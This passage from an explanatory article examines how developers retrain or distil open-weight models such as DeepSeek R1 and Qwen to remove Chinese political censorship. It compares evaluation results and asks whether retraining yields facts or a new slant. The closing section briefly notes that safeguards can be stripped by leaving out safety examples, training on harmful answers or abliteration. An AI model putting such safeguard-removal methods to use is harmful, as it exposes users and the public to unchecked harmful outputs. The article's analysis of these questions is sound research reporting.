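A developer can also train a new model on a Chinese model's output without copying its weights. CTGT, a San Francisco company, did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the resulting model acknowledged the internment of Uyghurs. Semafor reports that CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention China. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded the answers, and V4 Flash's censorship did not carry over to the new model.

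CTGT had expected some of the censorship to pass to the student through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. CTGT built the student mainly for financial reasoning, so the training text may have contained few questions about Chinese politics. If so, the experiment tests subliminal learning and doesn't show what happens when a student trains on thousands of censored answers. In the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues, a few dozen such answers were enough to make a Qwen model censor.

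DeepSeek's own distilled models fit this explanation. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked up some of R1's political refusals, but Casademunt and colleagues found that it gave false answers much less often than R1. Llama had probably learned to discuss these subjects before DeepSeek trained it, and a limited number of censored examples may have taught it some refusals without replacing most of its answers. It is harder to tell whether a Qwen-based student learned its censorship from R1, because Qwen2.5 itself gives mostly party-line answers in Chinese.

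American models may also pick up a slant toward the Chinese government's positions. Nous first intended to use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to help train Arete, but rejected it because its answers were too close to those positions. It chose Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, instead. Nous says it doesn't know the cause for certain. Nvidia may have trained Nemotron partly on text from Chinese models, or the slant may have come from web text, as it did in the experiments by Waight and colleagues.

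CTGT's study covers one teacher and one student, and it doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. A more informative experiment would train Llama and Qwen students on the same DeepSeek output, once with the political questions and once without them. That would show how much of the censorship comes from the examples and how much from the student's starting weights.

### Facts or a different slant

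A retrained model can stop repeating Beijing's position because it now states the facts, or because it has learned to repeat someone else's position. The companies' main tests were not designed to tell these apart:

| Model | Source of the training answers | Before | After | What counted against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Not disclosed | about 85% | 0% | Evasive or sanitised answers |
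| MAI-DS-R1 | R1 and Microsoft's models | about 55% | 0.7% | Not responding |
| Hirundo's Qwen | Not stated | 89.8% | 2.8% | Censorship, propaganda or bias |
| Arete-27B | Inkling | 22% | 1% | Propaganda |

The choice of answers matters most when the developer describes the goal as a set of values, which is not the same as accuracy. Nous says it trained its model "to reinforce Western values", and Hirundo speaks of "Western standards". Nous's test covers both matters of fact and matters that depend partly on judgement. Evidence shows that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, but informed people in democratic countries disagree about whether free markets serve people better than state planning.

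Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but it did not disclose the sources of its reference answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Its experts selected topics that China censors. Training on those topics alone could teach a model to criticise China readily without making it any franker about other governments. DeepLearning.AI welcomes R1 1776 as a way to fit a model to the user's values, but Perplexity chose the topics and answers, and users had no more say in them than in DeepSeek's.

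Despite this objection, an answer that says the army killed protesters is more accurate than a refusal or a denial, whoever trained the model. Readers can also check an answer that gives names, dates and sources. The objection is strongest for questions of interpretation, such as Taiwan's proper status, where a good answer would set out the competing claims.

Researchers can use Frank's matched prompts to check whether retraining has introduced a new slant. If a model became more accurate about Tiananmen but less accurate about Kent State, retraining would have replaced one slant with another. Researchers should also include questions on which Beijing's account is correct. For example, the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and a model that disputed this after retraining would have learned to contradict the Party rather than to answer accurately.

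Developers can also use honesty fine-tuning, which doesn't supply political answers. It recovered fewer facts from Qwen3 than an uncensored model can state, but no company had to decide how the model should answer questions about Taiwan.

### Other safeguards

Removing political censorship is most useful in practice when the censorship spoils answers to ordinary questions. An investor asking about Nvidia, for example, needs an assessment of the risk of war. CTGT's founder told Semafor that financial firms worry about how a model with inherited censorship would describe China's property market. The rules that led to this censorship do not apply to people outside China.

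In the model card for MAI-DS-R1, its uncensored version of R1, Microsoft warns that the model's political content could conflict with local laws and leaves compliance to whoever operates the model. A company that offered it to the public in mainland China would have to meet the content rules that R1's original censorship helps satisfy.

Semafor's article objects that if developers can strip out censorship this easily, they can strip out other safeguards too. CTGT's study doesn't settle whether removing censorship also weakens those safeguards, because it didn't test prompts that trigger general safety rules. Microsoft removed censorship and strengthened safeguards in MAI-DS-R1, but only because it deliberately added safety examples. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can leave those examples out, or train on answers to harmful requests. Leaving political censorship in place would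 not stop them, since they can already retrain or abliterate any open-weight model.
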